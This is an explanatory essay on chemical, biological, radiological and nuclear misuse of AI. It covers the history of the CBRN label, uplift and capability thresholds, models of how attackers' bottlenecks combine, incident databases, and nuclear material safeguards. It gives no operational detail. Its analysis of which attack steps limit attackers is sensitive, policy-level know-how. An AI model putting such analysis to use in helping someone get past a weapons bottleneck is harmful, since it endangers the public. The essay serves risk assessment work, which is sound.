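# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse of AI: one category, different bottlenecks

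## What the CBRN label covers and how it entered AI safety

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual grouping of unconventional weapons. Armies and emergency services have planned around this list, or shorter versions of it, since the middle of the twentieth century. In the 2020s AI companies and governments adopted the term for one kind of misuse, in which a person uses an AI model to help make or use such a weapon. The leading companies now test whether new models can provide this help before releasing them, and use the results to decide how strict the safeguards should be.

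The four kinds of weapon harm people by different means and on very different scales, and different obstacles stop a would-be attacker from getting each one. Grouping them in a single category could lead companies to focus their tests, safeguards or concern on the wrong risks.

### The four kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon kills or injures through the toxic properties of a substance. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) also includes the munitions and devices that deliver the substance. The poison harms the people it reaches but does not spread from them to others. Weight for weight, chemical weapons are many orders of magnitude less lethal than nuclear weapons, according to the physicist Panofsky in *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998).

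A biological weapon causes disease using an infectious agent, such as a bacterium or virus, or a toxin that a living thing produces. Some of these agents are contagious, so the harm can in principle spread from person to person, which is not true of chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Panofsky thought the potential lethality of biological weapons could rival that of nuclear weapons of the same weight, but called this potential undemonstrated and inherently uncertain because the effects take days to appear and depend heavily on local conditions.

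A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material so that the radiation injures people or makes a place unusable. A United Nations disarmament yearbook stresses that it does so "independently of nuclear explosions". One version is popularly called a dirty bomb. The security analyst Kallenborn, in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, sees little risk of immediate harm from such weapons and would rather call them weapons of mass disruption.

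A nuclear weapon releases the energy of fission or fusion in an explosion, and kills by blast, heat and radiation. Making one requires fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs killed about a quarter of a million people by Panofsky's count, with roughly a tenth of the explosive power of a modern warhead. Radiological weapons are easily confused with nuclear ones because both involve radioactivity, but a radiological weapon involves no chain reaction and needs no fissile material. A nuclear explosion produces fallout in addition to a blast that can level a city.

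### From arms control to emergency response

The older name for the group is "weapons of mass destruction", or WMD. Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, traces official use of the language of mass destruction back at least to November 1945, when it appeared in a communiqué from a meeting between US President Harry Truman and British Prime Minister Clement Attlee. In 1948 a United Nations commission adopted a definition of the term that covered atomic bombs, weapons that spread radioactive material, deadly chemical or biological agents, and anything invented later that could do similar damage. This definition already included all four members of today's group, although radiological weapons were then only an idea.

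This definition was made for diplomacy. Al Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force's Counterproliferation Center, explained its purpose in a 2013 paper for the center, *Discarding the Cold War WMD Construct*. The laws of war needed a line between conventional and unconventional arms, and arms-control negotiators needed to know which weapons they were discussing. One reason for grouping the weapons together was that a treaty restricting only nuclear weapons would achieve little if states could respond by building some other weapon capable of mass casualties.

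The military arrived at much the same grouping for practical reasons. The Army Chemical Review describes how the US Army's Chemical Corps gradually took on more of these hazards. Congress made the Chemical Warfare Service a permanent branch in 1920, and during the Second World War the War Department placed the American biological research programme under it. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic device in 1949, the corps added radiological detection, protection and decontamination. These jobs are grouped together because troops facing any of these hazards must detect it in the air or on the ground, keep it off their skin and out of their lungs, and clean up afterwards. The military shorthand changed from ABC (atomic, biological, chemical) to NBC, and then in the 1990s to CBRN, with the R added because of worry about dirty bombs.

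Civil defence then adopted the grouping. After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, the US government set out which federal bodies would manage the consequences of such an attack at home. The Gilmore Commission, a US panel on terrorism and homeland security, suggested in its first report that "CBRN terrorism" was a more accurate term than the "potentially misleading" WMD. It feared that exaggerating the threat would lead to bad policy. According to Mauroni, officials ignored this warning after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed.

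The grouping, then, largely organised the work of defenders, including shared suits and masks, detectors, decontamination and emergency response. Defenders need the same equipment and training however hard the weapon was to make. But the grouping was imperfect even for defence. Panofsky noted that masks and protective clothing can work quite well against chemical and biological weapons, while passive defences do little against a nuclear explosion.

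Mauroni also complained, more importantly for AI, that strategies written to counter hostile states came to cover small groups too, although such groups cannot match a national weapons programme. The label was still associated with mass death even when it was applied to these groups.

### The executive order of 2023

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the CBRN label a prominent place in US policy. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose AI models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its first example of such a risk is a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The word "synthesise" suits a chemical or a strand of DNA better than a nuclear bomb.

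The order's tasks were much narrower than its definitions. Its section on CBRN threats has "a particular focus on biological weapons". It commissioned a National Academies study on AI and biosecurity and a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, but nothing equivalent for the other three domains. Until official testing guidance existed, developers had to report test results on biological weapons, cyberattacks and some other risks, but not on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reporting rules applied at first to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did assign the Department of Energy to build tools to test for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats, but it didn't list radiological weapons among them.

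The Department of Homeland Security narrowed its focus in the same way when it assessed AI and CBRN threats for the president. Its report, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), warned that AI could improve hostile actors' ability to "conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office responsible, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that the president had asked about all four domains, but the office concentrated on chemical and biological threats. She said AI-assisted work was further along in those two domains and some models already contained relevant information. The Department of Energy, which has the radiological and nuclear expertise, was writing a separate classified report. The public report therefore mostly covered chemical and biological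 threats, and outsiders could not see the government's assessment of the other two.

The label can also group different risks together, as it does in a 2024 survey of AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis. The survey's pages on chemical and biological hazards discuss AI helping people make weapons, while its pages on radiological and nuclear hazards are mostly about the use of AI in running power plants and in the chain of command for nuclear launches. Both concerns are reasonable, but a company's test of whether a chatbot helps people make bombs doesn't show whether the military should let AI make launch decisions.

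President Donald Trump's administration rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, includes some similar tasks and expands voluntary oversight of the most advanced models without requiring a licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The CBRN label is still used in the European Union's AI Act and in AI companies' safety policies, though the wording of those policies varies a good deal.

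### Uplift and thresholds

The central idea in this field is uplift, the increase in what a person can do with an AI model over what the same person could do with other available tools. A correct and alarming-looking answer provides no uplift if a library or a search engine would have served as well. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, argues that one of the main questions to ask of any model is whether it has a distinct new role or repackages what is already online. Stewart expected a model that merely outlines a production process to add little, since books and websites probably cover the same ground. Stewart was writing about the models of early 2024, and warned that their limitations might disappear quickly.

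Uplift also depends on who receives it. Much of the concern is about novices, people with some basic technical schooling but no expertise in the weapon domain, though studies define the group differently. Novices typically lack tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill and judgement that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. For example, someone can follow a bread recipe exactly and still bake a bad loaf. Stewart described tacit knowledge as often an essential barrier to a novice attempting a complex task, and considered it unsettled whether a language model could hold such knowledge and pass it on.

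The bottleneck is the step that most limits an attacker, so easing the other steps changes little. It may be skill for one weapon and a material that governments guard for another. Callahan told Nover more generally that "the physical creation of these threats remains hard" and that many steps separate an idea from its execution.

AI companies turn these ideas into rules through capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company says stronger safeguards are needed. The company first tests the model, perhaps by asking it expert questions or by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. A score alone does not establish danger, so the company's staff must then judge whether the result implies real uplift, for what sort of person and towards what sort of weapon. If they conclude that the model has reached the threshold, or cannot rule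 it out, the company applies the stronger safeguards. These may include tighter security around the model and a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones.

A shared category can distort any step in this chain. Testers may put most of their effort into one domain and treat the result as covering all four. People may assume that a model that is dangerous in biology is also dangerous in nuclear physics, where it might add nothing of consequence, or a reassuring nuclear result may make the whole group look safer than it is. Misplaced safeguards also do harm. Stewart points out that classifiers can prevent nonproliferation researchers from using a model to analyse text about the weapons they are trying to control.

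### The dispute over a single category

People argued about whether to group these weapons together long before anyone worried about chatbots. Defenders of a common category have a good case. Kallenborn credits the framework for controlling chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with some of the most successful arms control ever, and argues that a broad category can include weapons that haven't been invented yet. The public also seems to see even the less destructive weapons in the group as different from other weapons. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 per cent of Americans favoured military intervention in Syria, but 63 per cent would if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people.

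AI companies have more practical reasons for using a single category. One rule is easier to write, explain and enforce than four. The people of concern may also overlap across domains, because a group that wants mass casualties may not care much which weapons it uses. If a company guards only one domain, it may push such a group towards another. The diplomats of 1948 had the same worry about states. Many safeguards also cover every domain at once, such as banning malicious users and protecting the model from theft.

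The critics answer that a shared name encourages shared remedies for different problems. Cirincione (2005), in *The End of "WMD"*, announced that the proliferation reference work *Deadly Arsenals* would drop the phrase because it "confuses officials, befuddles the public, and justifies policies" that more accurate assessments would not support. Enemark was especially wary of analogies between nuclear and biological weapons, which could lead governments to "inadequate or misdirected countermeasures". These writers were mostly attacking the term WMD. "CBRN" makes no claim about mass destruction, but Kallenborn, who defends the common category, thinks the newer term groups even more dissimilar things together. It adds radiological weapons, and because it considers only physical properties, it covers both an acid attack and a state chemical programme. Kallenborn also concedes that the grouping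 has no clear rationale beyond tradition and the aims of policymakers.

Writing about terrorism in 1998, Panofsky came closest to describing the problem as it appears with AI. Panofsky observed that the technical way to prevent a nuclear attack is to strictly control the weapons and fissile material. That approach is much weaker for chemical and biological weapons because the science is widely known and most of the ingredients have legitimate civilian uses, so prevention has to rely largely on intelligence and police work. Stewart set out to build one framework for all CBRN weapons, but likewise found that a full account of how AI could help would require examining each technology separately.

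The best arguments for a single CBRN category concern safeguards, while those against it concern how to measure and judge the risk. The two positions are partly compatible, because a company could run one classifier across all four domains and still set a different test in each for when to tighten it. Whether separate tests are worth the extra work depends on how much the obstacles to misuse differ between domains and how far a model can help a person past each one.

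## How one scarce step changes what AI help is worth

To carry out an attack with any of the four kinds of weapon, attackers must know what to make and how, obtain the material, have the skill to make a working weapon, and deliver it. The value of AI help with one of these steps depends on how hard the others remain.

### Stewart's five pathways

Stewart's 2024 framework sorts the help a language model might give with production into five pathways. The model could:

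- outline a production process and what it requires
- give technical assistance, helping the user fix problems as they arise
- write code that tests a design or simulates a step
- design parts
- send a design to a manufacturing service.

The list runs roughly from describing production to carrying it out, and Stewart wanted stricter controls towards the end. Stewart thought it would usually be disproportionate to stop models from giving outlines, but wanted companies to make sure models could never design weapon components. Export controls also cover technical assistance, so a company whose chatbot helps a foreign national with controlled technology might be breaking the law. Stewart also wanted evaluators to consider how practical any restriction would be, since people can run open-source models without the developer's safeguards.

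The framework describes kinds of help but doesn't compare their importance. It focuses on production, so it covers little about delivery or obtaining guarded material.

### Two ways of combining the steps

One way to work out what help is worth is to multiply. Each step gets a chance of success, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, and the chance of completing the attack is the product of them all:

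P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this product model for both cyber and biological attacks. Three steps that each have a one-in-two chance of success give a one-in-eight chance overall. If AI doubles the chance of success at any one step, it doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

The weakest-link model counts only the lowest chance:

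P = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

When one scarce step is the bottleneck, help with any other step changes nothing. Economists have long used related ideas to explain why a few scarce inputs can hold back a whole economy. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the formal versions to Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the defective gasket involved in the Challenger space shuttle explosion. Some economists now use such models to argue that the tasks AI can't do will limit the gains from the tasks it can.

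### A worked example

This example uses two imaginary domains, A and B. The numbers below are invented and describe no real weapon. The scarce step in A is obtaining the material, and in B it is skill. An AI model doubles the chance of success at the knowledge step in both, from 0.2 to 0.4.

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Material | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Skill in making | 0.5 | 0.1 |
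| Delivery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of the four | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Product after AI doubles knowledge | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Added chance of success | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Weakest link, before and after | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Harm if an attack succeeds | 100,000 | 100 |
| Added expected harm per attempt (product model) | 5 | 0.5 |

In the product model, the AI doubles the chance of a successful attack in both domains, but the increase is 100 times as large in B as in A. A successful attack in A does 1,000 times as much harm, though, so the AI adds 5 units of expected harm per attempt in A and only 0.5 in B. In the weakest-link model, the AI doesn't raise the chance of success in either domain.

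The ranking also depends on how many attempts people make. Anterola and colleagues calculate risk as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm done by a success. The table covers a single attempt in each domain. If people made ten times as many attempts in B, the added expected harm would be equal in the two domains. With more attempts than that, B would again be the greater concern.

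The product model also limits how much knowledge alone can help an attacker. Perfect knowledge would raise the chance of success in A only to 0.00025. Even with perfect skill and delivery as well, the chance would be only 0.001, which is the chance of getting the material. The overall chance can't exceed that of the least likely step, so this limit holds until that step becomes easier.

The two models also make different assumptions about whether groups that can do one step can also do the others. Suppose a thousand groups attempt B. By the figures in the table, 200 could manage the knowledge step and 100 the skill step. If the abilities are spread at random, about five groups can do every step, and doubling the number with knowledge raises that to about ten. But if the 100 skilled groups can also manage every other step, 100 groups succeed, and teaching the others adds none because they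 still lack the skill. Real attackers probably fall in between, since a well-funded and well-trained team tends to be better at several steps.

### Relative uplift, absolute uplift and expected harm

Relative uplift is the ratio of results with the AI model to results without it, while absolute uplift is the difference between them. In the example, the two domains have the same relative uplift, but absolute uplift is higher in B and added expected harm is higher in A. A company that sets a threshold for "significant" help without choosing among these measures hasn't decided which domain it would treat as more urgent.

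The AI company Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a trial of planning for biological weapons. People with only basic internet resources scored an average of 25 per cent on their plans, while people who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times. It had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that five times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk.

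*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes an absolute threshold instead. It would treat a model as an intolerable risk if the model adds at least 25 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, or to the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan. Anthropic's participants gained 38 points, which is well above that threshold, though the same result is acceptable under a relative one. Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and applied them as a precaution.

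Ratios also depend on the starting point. The control group scored 25 per cent, so a perfect score would have been only four times as high, and no result in this trial could have reached the fivefold threshold. In a domain where people start from almost nothing, a tiny gain can produce a very large ratio.

Neither figure measures the change in the chance of a real attack. Anthropic called such written exercises much weaker proxies for the real world, where hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence also matter. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. An average score gives credit for the parts someone got right, but in an attack one fatal error can make the whole attempt fail.

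A different weakness of the 25-point rule is that it applies to any single stage of an attack. In domain A, a 25-point gain in knowledge would cross the threshold but add only about six in 100,000 to the chance of a successful attack. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that novices' access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if they had almost no chance of using it because they couldn't get the material. It sets cautious thresholds anyway because reliable estimates of that chance don't exist. This is a reasonable response to missing evidence, but treating A and B alike for this reason doesn't show that they are alike.

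Other thresholds leave the measure vague or combine several ideas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to act on "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material. Google DeepMind refers to uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", which at least includes the consequences. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets a different likelihood threshold for each of the four domains. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), estimators judge an attacker's success rate with AI at each step, then check both whether that rate is realistic and whether the gain over the starting rate is reasonable.

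Estimating expected harm requires many more assumptions. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attempts it for one narrow case, an epidemic started by an individual or a very small group. Suppose AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus, and also helped with planning. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. This increase can be reported as roughly sevenfold, as less than one percentage point, or as 12,000 more expected deaths a year, and a reader who saw only one of these figures could be alarmed or unconcerned depending on which it was.

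### Where the simple models go wrong

Multiplying the chances in the product model is exact only if each chance assumes success at the earlier steps. The easiest mistake is to estimate each step separately and treat the results as independent. Anterola and colleagues also make separate estimates for different types of attacker, since a team with the laboratory skill to pass one step is more likely to pass the next.

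Help with an early step can also affect later ones. In some of the cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the preparatory steps practically always succeed, so AI can't raise their chance of success. But it can improve the quality of the preparation, which makes later steps more likely to work. An evaluator who measured only how often the preparation succeeds would record no uplift.

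Anterola and colleagues warn that a calculation with only one route per step can also understate the risk, because attackers who are blocked or fail on one route may still succeed by another. Suppose someone in domain B could get past the skill step by a second, independent route that also has a 0.1 chance of success. The chance of passing by at least one route is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19, which nearly doubles the chance of the whole attack.

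AI may also ease several steps at once. If it doubled both knowledge and skill in B, the overall chance would rise fourfold, from 0.005 to 0.02. In A, doubling everything except material would raise the chance eightfold, but only to 0.0004. The biology experts Righetti interviewed described layers of defence, each with holes. They mostly rejected the idea of one hard step that blocks every attempt, or whose removal would guarantee success. Removing one layer raises the risk somewhat, and removing several can multiply it. If they are right, the weakest-link model understates the risk in biology, though it could still be a fair approximation where one material is out of reach.

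Even a real bottleneck can move to another step. Suppose better training or equipment raised the chance at B's skill step from 0.1 to 0.5. Knowledge, at 0.2, would become the step least likely to succeed, and doubling it would add five times as much to the overall chance of success as before. AI advice that once made little difference could then matter a great deal, even if the model hadn't improved. This is a particular problem for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't effectively withdraw them once the bottleneck has moved.

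Anterola and colleagues think something like this is under way in biology. They point to AI tools that design biological molecules, plan laboratory work and guide people or robots through it. None of the work they cite shows AI helping someone complete a weapon from start to finish, but they conclude that the protection from the remaining physical and hands-on barriers is "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". The monitoring is weak now because most tests cover the early stages, where information matters most, and evaluators have no agreed tests for the later ones.

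A bottleneck found in one kind of attack may not carry over to another. For part of their cyber analysis, Anterola and colleagues applied estimates for ransomware attacks to the takeover of a corporate network, where different steps were the hard ones. Varying just two of those steps moved the estimated chance of success between about 5 and 12 per cent. If estimates transfer this poorly between two kinds of hacking, a company has little reason to expect to learn much about nuclear weapons from a bottleneck in biology.

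Weak links can help attackers as well as defenders. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that they slow the economic benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since damage to one link can do great harm. A would-be bomb-maker has to complete a whole chain of steps, and defenders can stop the attempt at any of them, but someone attacking a financial system or a laboratory's computers may need to break only one link in a chain that other people depend on.

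These complications make it hard to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. According to the forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* (2026), a company can conclude that a model falls short by pointing to one missing or uncertain step, but showing that the model can help people all the way to a new biological weapon would require something close to a complete demonstration, which the company couldn't ethically carry out. The post's example is CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says Anthropic assessed this threshold by testing whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised expertise, which makes a single scarce input decisive.

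The post proposes earlier warning levels tied to particular bottlenecks. A company would commit in advance to act on measurable results, such as how quickly people complete a task with AI or how often they have to correct the AI. That seems sensible, since a bottleneck may move, although the company would still have to choose the right bottlenecks to watch. Anthropic added protections to an earlier model, Mythos 5, even though it had concluded that the model did not meet CB-2, but that decision was left to the company's discretion.

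Better arithmetic can't make up for poor inputs. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help is 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave a lower central estimate, 0.6 per cent. Anterola and colleagues considered the evidence on biology too limited to set a numerical threshold. Righetti also notes that Bunn and Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. Formulas like these are most useful for finding the assumption that two people disagree about, which is often how hard the scarcest step is.

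## The historical record on nuclear and radiological material

Past attempts offer some evidence of which step has been hardest. The fullest public collection of them is POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors), a database that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, built from open sources. Binder and Ackerman introduced it to the research literature in *Pick Your POICN* (2021) because most writing on CBRN terrorism relied on theory or a few famous cases. The version they described contained 517 events from 1990 to 2017.

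### What the incident data show

POICN records attacks, plots, attempts to acquire material and "proto-plots", where the evidence shows only possible groundwork, such as a group hiring a scientist with a relevant specialty. *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents seek CBRN weapons, reports that 224 of the 517 events were actual uses. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) counts 400 chemical, 107 biological, 55 radiological and 18 nuclear events among the 517. These add up to 580 because some people pursued more than one kind of weapon.

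Binder's *Foundational Datasets* (2025) describes the successor database, which runs to 2024 and contains 593 events. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The approximate numbers below are calculated from Binder's percentages.

| Domain | Share of all events | Events | Attacks and attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 76.9% | 456 | 237 |
| Biological | 22.3% | 132 | 28 |
| Radiological | 9.6% | 57 | 10 |
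| Nuclear | 3.0% | 18 | 0 |

About half of the chemical events got as far as an attempted attack, compared with roughly a fifth of the biological events and a sixth of the radiological ones. The last radiological attack or attempt was in 2009. The nuclear events were all attempts to acquire material.

Over 35 years, the attacks killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845. The true totals are probably higher, because public information on 28 of the attacks is too limited to count the dead. Up to 2020, the database recorded no deaths from radiological or nuclear material. *CBRN Terrorism* (Binder and Ackerman, 2023) notes that most incidents in any domain caused few casualties and most would not count as the use of a genuine weapon of mass destruction.

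The table's nuclear row fits the idea that something stops everyone well before an attack, but a low count could also mean that few people wanted to try, so the table is not a reliable ranking of difficulty. Binder found very little sign of serious radiological or nuclear effort by insurgent groups and attributed this to their limited technical resources, but allowed that the groups may also have judged other weapons more useful.

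Eighteen failures are also weak statistical evidence. If all 18 nuclear events had been serious, independent attempts, each with a 15 per cent chance of success, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that every one failed. The count alone therefore can't show that the chance of success is tiny, and the case for that depends on what people know about the material.

Secrecy limits the data further, because a government that foiled a theft of nuclear material might have good reasons not to announce it. START's researchers used only public sources and did not interview investigators. The United States accounts for 21 per cent of events. It is similarly dominant in a companion database of individual perpetrators, and Binder suspects that much of this is due to its unusually open courts. All but two of the events that Chinese authorities reported over the whole period date from 1998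 and involve one group.

Abandoned plots are even harder to count. Binder knows of 32, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons instead. Other conventional attackers may have considered a CBRN weapon first without anyone finding out. The database also leaves out purely criminal cases. A separate collection of 71 such events includes at least 64 deaths.

The record is also complicated by hoaxes and mistaken reports. *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) explains how START grades each event's credibility, based on whether it happened and whether it involved CBRN material. Coders set aside sources they judge incompetent or biased, then count how many of the rest are independent. An event with only one independent source gets the lowest grade. Just over half of the events get the highest, which requires three independent sources, or two with opposing biases.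 Even well-attested events can be minor. One of the reported events is a private inquiry to a businessman about buying spent nuclear fuel. In the paper's analysis of 175 high-credibility events from 1998 to 2011, one distinct cluster consisted mainly of people who sought radiological or nuclear material in the years after September 2001 but did not possess it.

Nearly all of these events happened before anyone could ask a capable AI model for help. The last year with more than ten recorded events was 2017. The record can suggest which obstacles worked in the past, but it contains almost no evidence of how well they work when attackers have AI.

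### Why fissile material is the main nuclear barrier

For a non-state group, the most significant barrier to building a nuclear device is getting enough fissile material, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024). The Academies' committee, which advised the US government, considered expertise a lesser obstacle. In 1977, before the web existed, the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of the US Congress, thought a small group could possibly design a crude device if someone supplied the material.

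Governments own or regulate practically all fissile material because making it requires industrial-scale work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that production needs large, observable plants or gives off detectable emissions, while the final assembly of a weapon can be hidden. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material, which is both a constraint on would-be proliferators and a warning sign, since a small group couldn't hide the industry needed to produce it.

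The National Academies expect that an improvised nuclear device would be unreliable and much less powerful than a state's weapon, but could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people in a major city. Ackerman and Jacome treat nuclear weapons as the only CBRN weapons that always count as weapons of mass destruction. Whether a chemical, biological or radiological weapon counts depends on the attack.

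Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, which followed workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025, identifies the main bottleneck as access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge. It considers the nuclear domain better protected than biology or cybersecurity because of its physical barriers and mature security practices. Leading AI companies founded the Forum, and they benefit if the main responsibility lies with the people who guard the material. But the National Academies, which had no such interest, came to the same conclusion about material.

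### Safeguards and physical protection

Two international systems protect this barrier against different threats. The first, safeguards, is meant to catch governments that secretly divert material to weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of their civilian facilities. Inspectors visit declared sites, review operating records, and use seals and cameras to check that no material has gone missing between visits.

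After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had carried out extensive undeclared nuclear work, which checks on declared sites had largely missed. The IAEA and its member states responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access in countries that accept it. Allison and Herzog see this as part of a pattern in which detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis exposes a gap.

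Physical protection is meant to stop thieves and saboteurs. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which its members strengthened in 2005, requires them to protect civilian nuclear material and facilities and to make theft a crime. According to the Frontier Model Forum, operators put several independent layers of security around a target so that no single failure leaves it exposed, and they reserve the strictest measures for the most dangerous material. They aim to detect intruders early and delay them until a response force arrives.

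Both systems have legal gaps. The convention covers civilian material, and the NPT does not require the five nuclear-armed states it recognises to open their military stocks to inspectors. Protecting those stocks is mainly up to each government. Governments have also reduced the amount of material that needs guarding. In one joint programme, the United States and Russia turned 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from the Soviet weapons complex into reactor fuel.

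### Material outside regulatory control

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database gives a partial view of how often material escapes control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. States confirmed or thought it likely that 359 of these, nearly 8 per cent, involved trafficking or malicious use. Another 68 per cent probably did not, and the rest were undetermined. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* uses "undetermined" only for cases where the reporting state gave too little information to decide.

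Only 14 per cent of the incidents in the headline total involved nuclear material, a class that includes much material unusable in a weapon. About 60 per cent involved other radioactive material, and 26 per cent contaminated or other material. Many incidents are administrative failures such as unauthorised disposal, so the total is not a count of nuclear smuggling. Incidents with nuclear material have declined over the long term, while those with other radioactive material have increased. The IAEA links these trends to better detection, reporting and cooperation, so a rising count may partly reflect governments detecting more of the incidents that occur.

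The database covers only reported incidents, and in 2024 only 32 of the 145 participating states reported any, according to the IAEA. The agency doesn't know how many illicit sales succeed and finds it difficult to describe an illicit nuclear market. Where investigators established a motive, it was mainly money. Some sellers pass off harmless material as radioactive, so fraud distorts these figures much as hoaxes distort POICN.

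### The case that the barrier could fail

The National Academies called material the greatest obstacle but would not rule out theft from a state's arsenal. They also warned that war, political instability, corruption or a financial crisis could give a government or its officials reasons to help a terrorist group. Such help would substantially raise the chance of a working device. The Soviet Union's collapse showed that a nuclear-armed state can break up suddenly.

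Deliberate help from a government seems unlikely. Scientists can often narrow down where nuclear material came from, so a government that supplied a terrorist group would risk being identified and punished. The National Academies consider the transfer of a complete weapon highly unlikely. But the risk of punishment deters governments that control their arsenals much more than it deters corrupt officials or collapsing states.

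The disagreement matters for AI because a group that obtained the material would face a different bottleneck. In the previous section's invented domain A, where material was the scarce step, AI help with knowledge added only 5 units of expected harm per attempt. If someone handed over the material, the same help would add 5,000 units. Technical knowledge could therefore matter a great deal to a group that has material, even though it is of little use to the many groups without it. An evaluator who calls nuclear uplift negligible is relying on guards and governments to keep any group from getting material.

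After the Cold War, the US government supported better security for the material and also funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. Officials evidently thought expertise still mattered even when the material was guarded. If a future model could replace some of that expertise, it would weaken this second safeguard even if the material remained secure.

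### AI help to state programmes

States face a different problem, because a government with territory, money and an industrial base can make its own fissile material. Skill, time and the risk of discovery may matter more to it than initial access. Allison and Herzog argue that AI could replace some of the specialised staff a secret programme needs and, together with advances in manufacturing, make the programme less conspicuous. They cite a contrary view from Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes, as many did with earlier equipment. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because most countries already have people who know how to use it.

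Their formal model follows a race between two indices, one for technologies that help a state build weapons secretly, P(t), and one for technologies that detect such work, D(t):

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) starts at −30, meaning detection is well ahead. The enabling technologies then grow along an S-shaped curve, up to a ceiling that represents limits on material and industrial throughput, while detection improves in steps. Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt every 20 years on average and calculate how many would go undetected over a decade.

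| AI progress | Enabling technology doubles every | Ordinary detection | Much better detection | Ordinary detection, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Transformative | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

The last column includes states that would try only once detection had fallen far behind. On these assumptions, investing in detection nearly eliminates the risk when AI progress is slow but barely changes it when progress is fastest. In the fastest case, Allison and Herzog would put more weight on export controls, restrictions on the models themselves and efforts to reduce governments' desire for the bomb.

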